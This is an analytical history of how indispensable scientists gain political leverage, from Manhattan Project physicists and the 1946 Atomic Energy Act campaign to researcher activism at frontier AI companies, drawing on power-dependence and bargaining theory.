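# Political leverage of indispensable scientists from the nuclear era to frontier AI

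## What gives scientists leverage over a state

Scientists sometimes have political leverage over a government or company that depends on their knowledge and cannot quickly get it from anyone else. The best-known case began in the Second World War, when the United States gathered physicists, chemists and engineers into the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of them tried to influence what the government did with their work, as did some of their successors at the state-funded laboratories that designed and maintained nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The question of leverage now also arises at frontier AI companies, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of their time and compete for a limited number of researchers.

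Leverage is the ability to change a decision because the decision-maker would lose more by refusing than by conceding. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treated power as a property of a relationship, not of a person. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B wants what A provides and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. A bomb designer can therefore have a great deal of power over a defence ministry and none over a landlord. The designer also depends on the ministry if there is nowhere else to do the work, and whichever side needs the other less has the advantage.

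Prestige is easy to confuse with leverage because the same people often have both. Emerson asked whether people value physicists above plumbers because physicists contribute more or because they are harder to replace, and thought scarcity had historically been the deciding factor. But Emerson also described prestige as a reward that a group can give a valued member it fears losing. Status is easy for the group to give, and it gives the member a reason to stay. A medal or a committee seat can therefore make a scientist more dependent on the state.

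Access gets a scientist a hearing but not leverage, since a minister can listen to an adviser every week and lose nothing by ignoring the advice. Being right does not guarantee leverage either. The labour-law scholars Dau-Schmidt and Ellis point out in *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions* that bargaining is not a detached inquiry into truth or justice. A scientist who changes a minister's mind with a good argument has used persuasion rather than leverage. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which has happened, because a government that gives way under pressure has every reason to say that the argument convinced it.

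### Replacement time

Scientists are indispensable to the extent that the state cannot replace them as quickly as it needs to. This depends little on their rank. The sociologist David Mechanic, writing in 1962 about secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates, listed being hard to replace as one source of the power that people at the bottom of an organisation have over those above them. The useful measure is replacement time, which is how long it takes to restore the work after the people who do it stop or leave.

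In a hypothetical case, a team building a device for a state threatens to quit unless the state grants a demand. Finding and training a new team would take 12 months, and the state would lose 10 units for each month of delay, or 120 in total. If it would lose only 80 by granting the demand, it should grant it. Now suppose the state trains understudies and has the team write manuals, so that replacement takes only 6 months. The state would then lose 60 by refusing and still lose 80 by granting the demand, so it should refuse. The scientists have less leverage because the state can replace them sooner, even though their skill, their fame and the merits of their case haven't changed.

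The largest demand worth granting equals the replacement time multiplied by the monthly loss from delay. At 10 units a month, a demand for 80 fails once replacement takes less than 8 months. It also fails if the monthly loss falls far enough. After a war ends, the loss might be only 5 units a month, so even a 12-month wait would total 60. This assumes that the state believes the threat. If it gives the team an even chance of backing down, the expected loss from refusing the original demand drops from 120 to 60, and the state may prefer to refuse.

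Training understudies is only one way for the dependent side to improve its position. Emerson derived four, and each has a plausible version for a state that depends on its scientists:

- It can come to want the weapon less.
- It can find other suppliers, for instance by opening a second laboratory.
- It can give the scientists status, so that they value the relationship more.
- It can cut off their alternatives, for instance by restricting travel or agreeing with other employers not to hire them.

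### Tacit knowledge and codification

Manuals shorten the time needed to replace a scientist, but they rarely eliminate it, because scientists also rely on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people learn by practice and have not fully written down. Some knowledge is hard to codify, or turn into documents, software or procedures that others can use.

Books in Progress recounts a study of Xerox service technicians that the ethnographer Julian Orr published in 1996 as *Talking About Machines*. Orr found that the technicians solved their most baffling faults by discussing them. The most instructive part of these discussions was the "war stories" they told each other about how one of them had worked through a bewildering problem. If technicians shared the hardest knowledge about copiers through stories, a state should expect manuals to capture only part of what a weapons designer knows,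 though we can't tell from a study of repair workers how large that part is.

When scientists write down how they do their work, they make it safer and easier to check, but they also make themselves easier to replace.

### Four routes to influence

A scientist who wants to change a decision can withhold work, advise in private, persuade the public or leave for a rival. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) surveys six years of campaigning by AI researchers and other technology workers, and includes recent examples of all four.

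Withholding work can succeed quickly. In April 2018, 50 researchers pledged to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university. They believed one of its research centres was working with the arms company Hanwha Systems to develop autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons, though this was no real concession if it had never meant to.

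In private, AI researchers talked to national diplomats at the United Nations negotiations on autonomous weapons, and a group of 52 experts, including researchers, drafted ethics guidelines for the European Commission. By the time Belfield wrote, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had also signed an open letter on autonomous weapons. Belfield credits the whole effort with putting the subject firmly on the international agenda, but concedes that it had produced no ban.

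Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, advised researchers in 2019 to "vote with their feet", because they were in short supply. In a small survey of British technology workers, 16% of those in AI had already left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard vocabulary for these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation, and voice means trying to change it from within. Advice and protest are voice, and resignation is exit. A strike falls between the two, because the employer temporarily loses the strikers' work but the strikers intend to keep their jobs.

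The state has to wait for replacements only when scientists stop work or leave. Leaving for a rival does further harm because the rival gains the scientist's skills. A public campaign works through voters or customers, so even an easily replaced scientist can run one. Private advice gives a scientist leverage in the strict sense only if the decision-maker has nobody else to ask or suspects the scientist will resign if ignored.

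### Working conditions and the use of the product

Scientists' leverage depends as much on what they ask for as on how they ask. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment and misconduct. According to Belfield, this protest over working conditions helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff, a rule that had kept their complaints out of court. Employees had also won a dispute over how others would use the product earlier that year, when Google decided not to renew its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract that thousands of its staff opposed.

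The arithmetic of replacement suggests that the second kind of win should usually be harder to get from a state. In the invented case, better pay or looser secrecy rules might set the state back 20 or 80 units, so scientists can win them by threatening a delay that would set it back 120. If the team instead demands that the state never build the device, the state would lose everything it hoped to gain from the device by conceding, but only a year by refusing. A state that wants the device will normally accept the delay. Scientists can win such a demand if they are nearly impossible to replace, or if the state was already unsure about building the device. A company is often an easier target, because it can drop one contract and keep the rest of its business.

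### Experts as a community

Some experts influence governments mainly through advice rather than labour. The political scientist Peter Haas studied networks of specialists whom governments consult when they do not understand a problem. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, Haas (1992) called such a network an epistemic community and defined it by four things its members share: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what in their field, standards for judging whether a claim is sound, and a policy aim.

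Scientists begin to gain influence when leaders cannot foresee the consequences of their choices and ask specialists. The specialists' answers shape what those leaders take their own interests to be. If some of these specialists then take permanent posts in ministries and international bodies, their views can outlast the original crisis. In Emerson's terms, the state depends on the experts for understanding, and a competing group of experts gives it another source.

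Haas concluded that how far states follow experts' preferences still depends heavily on the distribution of power among states. John Ikenberry, a contributor to the same issue, studied the economists who helped plan the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War. He found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict.

Experts also don't have to agree on everything to have leverage. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credited an American epistemic community with a key role in creating the international practice of nuclear arms control. That community was made up of several factions with some common ground against shared rivals.

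### Belfield's conditions for success

Belfield's contribution was to apply both this theory and bargaining theory to AI researchers. Belfield adopts a definition of bargaining power as the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own. An appendix adds veto players, the political scientist George Tsebelis's term for actors who must agree before the status quo can change. Belfield lists conditions for success under each approach, taken from the political scientist Mai'a Cross for the first theory, Dau-Schmidt and Ellis for bargaining theory, and Tsebelis for veto players.

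| Approach | Condition | Belfield's verdict on AI researchers in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | The issue is uncertain and prominent | Met, though the novelty will fade |
| | Experts have access to decision-makers and understand them | Met |
| | Respected data exist, the issue concerns technical systems, and the experts' aims fit existing norms | Met, but with no data on the human toll of autonomous weapons |
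| | Experts act early or in a technocratic phase | Met, though the terms of debate are hardening |
| | Experts are credible and more united than their rivals | Met so far, in doubt on military work |
| Bargaining | Nature of the product | Favourable: services need constant upkeep, and consumers can object |
| | Structure of bargaining | Unfavourable: few unions, many non-disclosure agreements |
| | Technology of production | Favourable: skilled replacements are hard to find |
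| | General economic conditions | Favourable: demand for researchers exceeds supply |
| | Commitment to collective action | Fairly strong |
| Veto players | Number of players | Not particularly high |
| | Distance between their positions | Wide |
| | Unity within the group | Fairly strong |

Belfield's argument depends mostly on two of these conditions, the shortage of researchers and their shared culture. Belfield expected both to come under strain. Universities were training more people, and a larger field whose members had not all attended the same small conferences might be less united. Companies might also move from research to routine implementation, which needs less skill. Published estimates of the number of existing researchers differed more than tenfold.

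The lists are more useful as questions than as a tested theory. Belfield drew them mostly from campaigns that had worked and did not systematically compare these with failures. Belfield was also an associate fellow of one of the research centres that the paper lists as products of the activism.

Some conditions for leverage change when the employer is a state. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis ask whether an employer can stockpile its product, because one that can is able to outlast a strike. Google cannot stockpile tomorrow's searches, but a government with a store of finished warheads can wait much longer for its designers to return.

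The veto-player idea also has limits. Belfield described American military AI as a game with three players, though managers and the government seem to have thought there were only two until the staff objected. But the law does not require the staff's consent, so their veto lasts only as long as they are hard to replace. A veto also only blocks change, so it is more useful against a new project than against one already under way.

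### Acting together, and punishment

The invented team acted as one person, which real teams seldom do. Suppose that half of the scientists stay. They keep part of the work going and teach the newcomers, so the delay shrinks from 12 months to perhaps 4. The state now loses 40 units by refusing and can easily turn down a demand for 80. Each scientist has a reason to stay, since strikers risk their careers while everyone shares in whatever the strike wins. This is why Dau-Schmidt and Ellis include employees' willingness to keep up a strike among their five factors. Emerson also counted uniting weaker parties into a single collective actor as a basic way to correct an imbalance of power, with organised labour as the example.

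The employer can also retaliate. If scientists value winning their demand at 30 units but expect to lose 50 in jobs and reputation by walking out, they will probably keep working, however much their absence would hurt the state.

Law strongly affects workers' bargaining power. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis note that a government can strengthen workers by banning permanent replacements for strikers, or weaken them by outlawing boycotts aimed at third parties. American labour law does not protect the right of managers, supervisors and many professionals to organise, and a senior researcher at a company could easily fall into one of those groups.

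Unlike a company, a state can make it a crime to take secrets to a rival. It can also withdraw a scientist's security clearance, the official permission to see classified information, which shuts the scientist out of every laboratory in the field at once. But punishing people it still needs causes the delay it wants to avoid. The state loses least by punishing a single prominent scientist whose colleagues will keep working.

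## Manhattan Project scientists and the decision to use the bomb, 1939 to 1945

Scientists had more influence over the United States' decision to start work on an atomic bomb than over how it used one. In 1939 Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He drafted a letter asking President Franklin Roosevelt to fund research on fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, and Albert Einstein signed it because his name carried more weight.

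The letter reached Roosevelt through a friend of his but achieved little at first, as Zachary Lerangis recounts in Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021). Roosevelt's staff set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, a veteran research bureaucrat. The committee authorised $6,000 but took months to pay it. Szilard had also suggested that the government appoint a go-between with the physicists, and had himself in mind, but the government did not appoint one.

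In the spring of 1940 Szilard drafted another letter for Einstein, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*. It warned the White House that without research funds, Szilard would publish a paper on how a chain reaction in uranium could work. The money soon came. We can't be sure that the threat produced it, but this is the nearest thing to a successful use of leverage in the wartime story. A threat to stop work would have been useless because the government barely wanted the work, but publication would also have helped German physicists. Szilard asked only for the funds, not for any say over a future weapon. Few of his colleagues were thinking that far ahead. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens found in *Nuclear Fission* that the discovery of fission prompted relatively little moral reflection in 1939.

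### How Bush and Groves took control

The American programme became serious in 1941, when Britain's MAUD committee, which included physicists working on fission, reported that a bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 and would be decisive. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research agency, took the report to Roosevelt and won approval in one meeting. Roosevelt kept decisions about the bomb's use for himself, and would consult the vice president, the secretary of war, the Army chief of staff, Bush and Bush's deputy James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard. This group included none of the physicists doing the research. In June 1942 Bush asked for an all-out effort, and Roosevelt's approval, which the historian Alex Wellerstein reproduces on the blog Restricted Data, read in full "VB OK FDR". Bush eventually brought in General Leslie Groves to run the project.

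For months before the British report arrived, American physicists had been urging Bush and Conant to take fission seriously. Bush told one of them, Ernest Lawrence, that he could complain through the internal machinery or be "utterly on the outside". Bush also disregarded an unofficial copy of the British report and waited for the official one. Palladium sensibly attributes this to the flood of proposals he faced, all presented as vital to the war. But Bush had founded his own research organisation in 1940 by going round the established channels, as he later cheerfully admitted, and he objected to other people doing the same once he was in charge.

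Groves restricted what research groups could tell each other, put Szilard under surveillance and considered imprisoning him. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, reports that the Army ordered scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which designed the reactors for making plutonium, to meet only in twos and threes. John Simpson, a young physicist there, later recalled not knowing that senior colleagues were already discussing the questions that troubled him. The younger scientists held seminars anyway. But to organise a joint refusal, scientists needed to know who else would join, and these rules made that hard to learn within one laboratory and harder still between Chicago and Los Alamos, where the bomb's designers worked.

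### Bohr's private appeal

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had better access to political leaders than almost any other scientist. After escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, he visited Los Alamos and began to argue that only an early agreement with the Soviet Union could prevent a nuclear arms race. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) describes how admirers got him meetings with both Roosevelt and Winston Churchill in 1944. Roosevelt seemed interested, but Churchill was furious and told his science adviser that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". That September the two leaders signed a memorandum rejecting the proposal.

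Churchill lost nothing by refusing Bohr's argument. Einstein suggested something much riskier, that he and Bohr inform leading scientists in other countries themselves. Byers notes that Bohr declined because this would break wartime security rules. Bohr had also worked on a central part of the bomb, but as Wellerstein points out on Restricted Data, he never used that contribution as political leverage, even after the war.

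### Rotblat's exit

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had joined only because he feared a German bomb. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, he says he decided to leave in October, when the head of the British team told him that, according to intelligence, the Germans were not working on one.

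The security office, rather than the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had to approve Rotblat's release. The head of security produced a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the agents had invented much of it. The security head conceded that the dossier was worthless, but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

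In Hirschman's terms, this was exit without voice. One experimental physicist was unlikely to delay the project by leaving. His departure might have mattered more if it had made his colleagues consider leaving too, but the security office prevented that.

Rotblat later gave several reasons why other scientists stayed on the project. The most common was scientific curiosity, and those who gave this reason thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the bomb and were content to let others decide. These are one man's recollections from four decades later, so we can't determine from them how many people held each view.

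### The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel

Szilard kept trying to reach the president. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt again in March 1945 to get Szilard an appointment, but Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened. Harry Truman's White House sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking" had made a bad impression on him.

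Byrnes also sat on the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up to advise on atomic energy. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) reproduces the notes of its 31 May meeting, which include a discussion of "undesirable scientists". On 1 June the committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Some historians believe Truman made up his mind the same day.

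Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, told his staff about the committee on 2 June, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Byers doubts that he told them what it was going to recommend, so they may not have known how late in the process they were. A group of seven under the Nobel laureate James Franck, including Szilard, finished a report on 11 June.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because Soviet scientists already understood the basic physics. It warned that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control, and that it would be better to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. It argued that even people who thought control hopeless should want to wait, since the arms race would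 begin in earnest once other countries knew the bomb worked, and America could use the delay to extend its lead. Franck and his colleagues guessed that rivals would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The Franck Report made a good argument but contained no threat. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), Franck took it to Washington, where officials falsely told him that Stimson was away. Compton added a covering memo claiming that the report had left out two considerations in favour of using the bomb. Byers finds this claim false and thinks Compton meant to weaken the report's effect. Army censors later inked out parts of the text.

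The committee's own scientific advisers, Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, gave it a different answer. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they reported on 16 June that scientific opinion was divided. They could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They added that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in atomic energy and no special competence in the political problems it raised.

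von Hippel complains that the committee had asked them too narrow a question, about whether a demonstration could end the war, and had ignored what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack. That is only partly fair to the panel. Its first recommendation was to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it and to invite their ideas on cooperation. According to a history on the website of OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, the Interim Committee accepted the panel's view on military use on 21 June. On the Soviet Union it settled for having Truman mention a new kind of weapon at the coming Potsdam conference. The panel prevailed where it endorsed the existing plan and got much less where it proposed a change.

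The panel was still useful to the officials, because they could now choose between two groups of eminent physicists. In its account of Stimson's Interim Committee, the Nuclear Museum suggests that the committee created the panel partly to appease discontented scientists. Its examples of this discontent are the Franck Report and Szilard's later petition, but both came after the panel was created, so they can't have been the cause.

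### The Chicago poll and Szilard's petition

In July Compton had Farrington Daniels, another director at the Chicago laboratory, poll the scientists there. About 250 people received the question, according to Ptak (2008). *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports 150 votes.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most effective for a prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
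| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese observers, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapon secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Supporters and opponents of immediate full use could both cite this result, since 87% chose one of the first three options, which accepted full military use at some point, and 85% chose one of the last four, which called for something other than immediate full use. The result is also hard to interpret because the ballot didn't define the "military demonstration in Japan" that the largest group chose. It could mean an explosion over empty ground or the bombing of a naval base. It is also unclear whether the voters knew that the bomb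 worked. Daniels's memo dates the poll to Thursday 18 July, though that day was a Wednesday, while Ptak places it before the first test on 16 July.

Only 19 of the 150 voters in the poll wanted to rule out military use of the bomb during the war, so a strike to stop the bomb altogether would have had little support even in the most sceptical laboratory. A demand for a warning or a demonstration first might have had majority support.

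Szilard's petition was closer to that majority's view. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Its 70 signers included Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner. About a dozen worked in biology or health, and many were junior chemists or research assistants. According to the broadcaster WGBH, Groves had the petition classified and made sure Truman did not see it.

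By then the government could easily do without most of the signers. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) observes that once the Chicago laboratory had met its main challenge, the project's focus moved elsewhere and the laboratory's scientists had time for second thoughts. They had this time because the Army no longer urgently needed their work. Someone in the project later drew up lists classifying the signers as "Important" or "Not Important", often with the dates on which their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published the text of Szilard's petition online, infers that officials used these lists for retaliation.

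### Do only decision-makers count?

Lerangis and Samo Burja concluded from this history that only decision-makers reliably affect decisions. The failures of Bohr, Franck and Szilard support this conclusion, as does the success of Bush, who had a post, an organisation and a president who listened to him. Lerangis adds in Palladium that Szilard could get colleagues to sign petitions but had "no leverage" when it mattered, partly because he had not organised them.

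But the conclusion is too simple. Szilard was not a decision-maker in 1940, when his threat seems to have worked, and neither were the British physicists whose findings changed American policy in 1941. Bush became a decision-maker by lobbying people who already were. If anyone who changes a decision counts as a decision-maker afterwards, the claim is true by definition, and scientists can't use it to decide what to do.

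Even scientists with access to senior officials had limited influence. In September 1944 Bush and Conant warned Stimson about the limits of secrecy and the danger of an arms race, and raised the need for international inspection. Bohr had made much the same case, and like him they did not get international control. The historians Burr surveys disagree about how much even Truman decided. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that he made a real choice between diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that he would use the bomb, and Robert Norris describes his decision as one "not to override previous plans". By the summer of 1945, stopping the bomb meant reversing a plan backed by years of work and money, which was hard for insiders too.

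### The leverage they did not use

The scientists at Los Alamos probably had leverage for about half a year but did not use it. Before late 1944 a threat to stop work would have been hard to believe, because many of them wanted to beat Hitler to the bomb at least as badly as the government did. After the test in July 1945 a threat would have come too late. Szilard acknowledged in his petition that the bombs were in the Army's hands. In between, the German danger had faded and the bomb was unfinished. Rotblat remembered that the laboratory was still struggling with basic problems in implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by crushing its core with explosives. If a few dozen people working on implosion had left together, the Army would have had trouble replacing them quickly.

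The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. If that is right, a strike by the scientists that delayed the bomb by only three to five months could have kept it out of the war. But historians still dispute the survey's conclusion, and nobody at Los Alamos could have known it at the time. A physicist who expected an invasion had good reason to think that a strike would lead to more American deaths.

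A strike would also have been dangerous. Some of the project's scientists were soldiers, including two who signed the Chicago petition, and the Army could order them to stay. Groves had shown with Szilard how he treated troublesome civilians. A walkout might well have collapsed within days. Nobody tried one, so we can't conclude that the scientists were powerless. But many of those with doubts put off the argument until the bomb worked, and by then the government no longer needed their consent. The scientists organised across the project's sites only after the war, when they lobbied in Washington over who would control atomic energy.

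## The campaign for civilian control of atomic energy, 1945 to 1947

The atomic scientists had their first clear political success in the year after the war. They helped stop a bill that many of them thought would leave the Army in charge of atomic research, and helped pass another that put a civilian commission in charge. They had much less success against secrecy, and they failed to get international control of atomic energy, which most of them wanted more than anything in the domestic law.

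### The May–Johnson bill

Lawyers for the War Department drafted the first bill with help from Bush and Conant, and Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced it on 3 October 1945. The bill would have created a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy, both of whom could be military officers. The commission would have taken custody of ores, plants, patents and technical information. It would also have had full power over research on splitting or transmuting atoms, however small the experiment. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes these terms, relying mainly on Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), the standard history of the scientists' movement.

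Anyone who broke the commission's security rules could have faced ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. The maximum rose to thirty years and $300,000 for passing on information with intent to endanger American interests.

Groves, Bush and Conant told Congress that the commission needed these powers because only government control could prevent misuse, according to Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, three of the four scientists who had advised the government on using the bomb, endorsed the bill in a telegram on 11 October. Oppenheimer sounded less sure in person, telling a congressional committee that he didn't know much about the bill, but that "a wise commission could operate with almost complete freedom" under it. He wanted a law quickly so that physicists could get back to work and the government could start negotiating with other countries. Compton,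 the fourth adviser, did not sign the telegram and told Congress that he disliked the security provisions.

Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge doubted that the commission would be wise. The physicist Herbert Anderson reported that people at Chicago expected an Army man to be administrator and a Navy man to be deputy, and the part-time commissioners to leave most decisions to them. Drueding thinks this misread the bill, which was not an overt attempt to secure military control. The scientists objected even more to the bill's failure to allow for a future international agreement. Howard Curtis of the Oak Ridge association said that a foreign scientist would take it to mean that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way".

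Scientists at Los Alamos were slower to object, which Drueding attributes to their wartime experience. The Army had kept research groups apart at Chicago and Oak Ridge, but at Los Alamos Oppenheimer had insisted that scientists with clearance could discuss their findings with each other. This made them more willing to believe him when he said that public opposition would be counterproductive. He had also been their director, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the looser rules and how much from loyalty to him.

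### From local associations to a lobby

Scientists at the main laboratories formed associations soon after the bombing of Hiroshima, but said little in public for two months because the War Department had asked them for "the greatest possible reserve". They began to speak out when they saw the bill. May had allowed only one day of hearings, on 9 October, and had heard mainly from the bill's supporters. The physicists Szilard and Edward Condon and the chemist Harold Urey called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Within a week several scientists were working out of a Washington hotel and visiting members of Congress.

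May gave way and held a second day of hearings on 18 October. Szilard and Anderson testified that such strict rules would keep young scientists out of the field. This was a mild form of a threat to leave, because they were predicting what others would do rather than announcing their own plans. The organised campaign kept to lobbying, but Time's *The Guilty Men* reported that a few scientists talked of violating the Army's security regulations to force a showdown. That would have resembled Szilard's 1940 threat to publish, but with prison as a likely result.

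By early November the local associations had founded a national body, the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. It began with a small Washington office and one secretary. Only six of the 23 delegates there in November were 35 or older. Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Fermi, Compton and Conant stayed out of the movement. The federation's *Reinvention and Renewal* reports that about a thousand scientists organised at the various sites and that Newsweek called them the "reluctant lobby".

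The thousand young scientists had few votes themselves, so they found allies who could reach more voters, including the League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large union federation. People all over the country wrote to Congress to oppose the bill. The House committee narrowed the commission's powers and softened the penalties in late October, but this did not satisfy the critics. Truman's aide John Snyder also criticised the bill for neglecting peaceful research, and the administration began to withdraw its support in November. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican from Michigan, had held the bill up in the Senate with a procedural manoeuvre, and by December it had failed.

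### The McMahon bill and the Canadian spy ring

Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut, took over the issue as chairman of a new Special Committee on Atomic Energy. Condon advised the committee, and scientists were its main witnesses when hearings began on 27 November. They also taught the senators basic nuclear physics.

The bill McMahon introduced on 20 December met nearly all the scientists' objections. It gave control to full-time civilian commissioners, set penalties no harsher than those in the Espionage Act and provided that later international agreements would override it. *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a history from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium for the bomb, notes that the bill also included a section on the free sharing of basic scientific information. Truman backed the main principles in a letter of 1 February 1946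 (Truman Library, 1946). He wanted a commission "composed exclusively of civilians" and controls on information that would not stifle research.

Groves thought the bill weak on security. Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill* adds that he objected to civilian custody of the weapons and to the requirement that commissioners work full-time, because he thought more eminent people would accept a part-time post. Navy Secretary James Forrestal wanted a formal link between the commission and the military. The bill still seemed to be doing well until 16 February, when news broke that Canada had uncovered a spy ring passing information to the Soviet Union, some of it about the bomb.

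In *Liminal 1946* (2013), Wellerstein writes that Groves had leaked the spy story to the press. Groves was not very worried about the spies, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important. But the news was useful against the opponents of secrecy, and letters supporting McMahon's bill almost stopped. Groves then said publicly that "loose talk among irresponsible scientists" and disclosures in the Senate hearings had let out more information in four weeks than the country had lost in the whole war.

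On 12 March Vandenberg proposed an amendment creating a military board that could examine all of the commission's business. The commission would have to consult the board on anything the board thought relevant to defence. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington in response and got a meeting with General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff. Eisenhower was enthusiastic about limiting the military's role, and with his support Hogness and Vandenberg rewrote the amendment to cover only military applications. Some of Hogness's colleagues thought he could have won more if he had asked.

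The scientists did worse on secrecy. In April legislators retitled the bill's information section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and reversed its basic rule, so that nuclear information would be secret until the commission released it. Federation leaders decided to accept the changes and get the bill passed as fast as they could. The Senate passed it by voice vote on 1 June.

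Opponents in the House accused the bill's scientific supporters of disloyalty. The House passed the bill on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, with 71 amendments. One would have put a military representative on the commission, but Time reported that the House dropped this amendment when the two chambers reconciled their versions. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August.

### What the scientists got from the Act

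| Subject | McMahon's bill, December 1945 | Act of August 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Full-time civilians | Five full-time civilians |
| Formal military role | No liaison body | A Military Liaison Committee, and an officer in charge of the military division |
| Nuclear information | Open unless the commission restricted it | Restricted unless the commission released it |
| Harshest penalty for disclosure | No more than under the Espionage Act | Death or life imprisonment |
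| Later international agreements | Would override the law | Would override the law |

Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied Congress, thought civilian control was mostly an appearance. In The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*, he called the result "terrible but not as bad as it might have been". He complained, wrongly, that the commission had to give its information to the liaison committee but got none in return. The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* required each to keep the other informed. The liaison committee could not overrule the commission, but it could take objections to decisions on military matters to the secretary of war or the navy, who could take them to the president.

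Furry had a better case on secrecy. The Act defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing their explosive material, or using that material to generate power. A court could impose death or life imprisonment for disclosing such data only if the person intended to injure the United States and the jury recommended the sentence. Even so, the scientists had protested against the May–Johnson bill, which had a maximum sentence of thirty years, and then supported one that allowed the death penalty. They did gain some protection for people who were only careless. The May–Johnson bill would have allowed ten years in prison for breaking any security rule, while the Act reserved its ten-year sentence for people who had reason to believe that their disclosure would harm the United States or help another country.

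As Wellerstein recounts in *A tale of openness and secrecy* (2012), nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had worked on radar rather than the bomb during the war, set out to show how much of the bomb's design they could work out from published sources. Their manuscript described implosion, which was still secret. An official accused them of having seen classified reports, and one of them replied that the word "implosion" was in the dictionary. They agreed to drop the section after Groves insisted. The Act made their position worse, because "all data" could be read to include designs by private citizens who had never seen a government secret.

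The Act also weakened the scientists' bargaining position, though few of them seem to have worried about this. The commission owned all the fissionable material, such as plutonium, and every plant able to make enough of it for a bomb. Scientists could still do nuclear research at universities, but anyone who wanted to design weapons had only one potential employer. The FBI also had to investigate a newcomer's "character, associations, and loyalty" before the commission or its contractors could give that person access to restricted data. The government soon used such checks against members of the scientists' movement.

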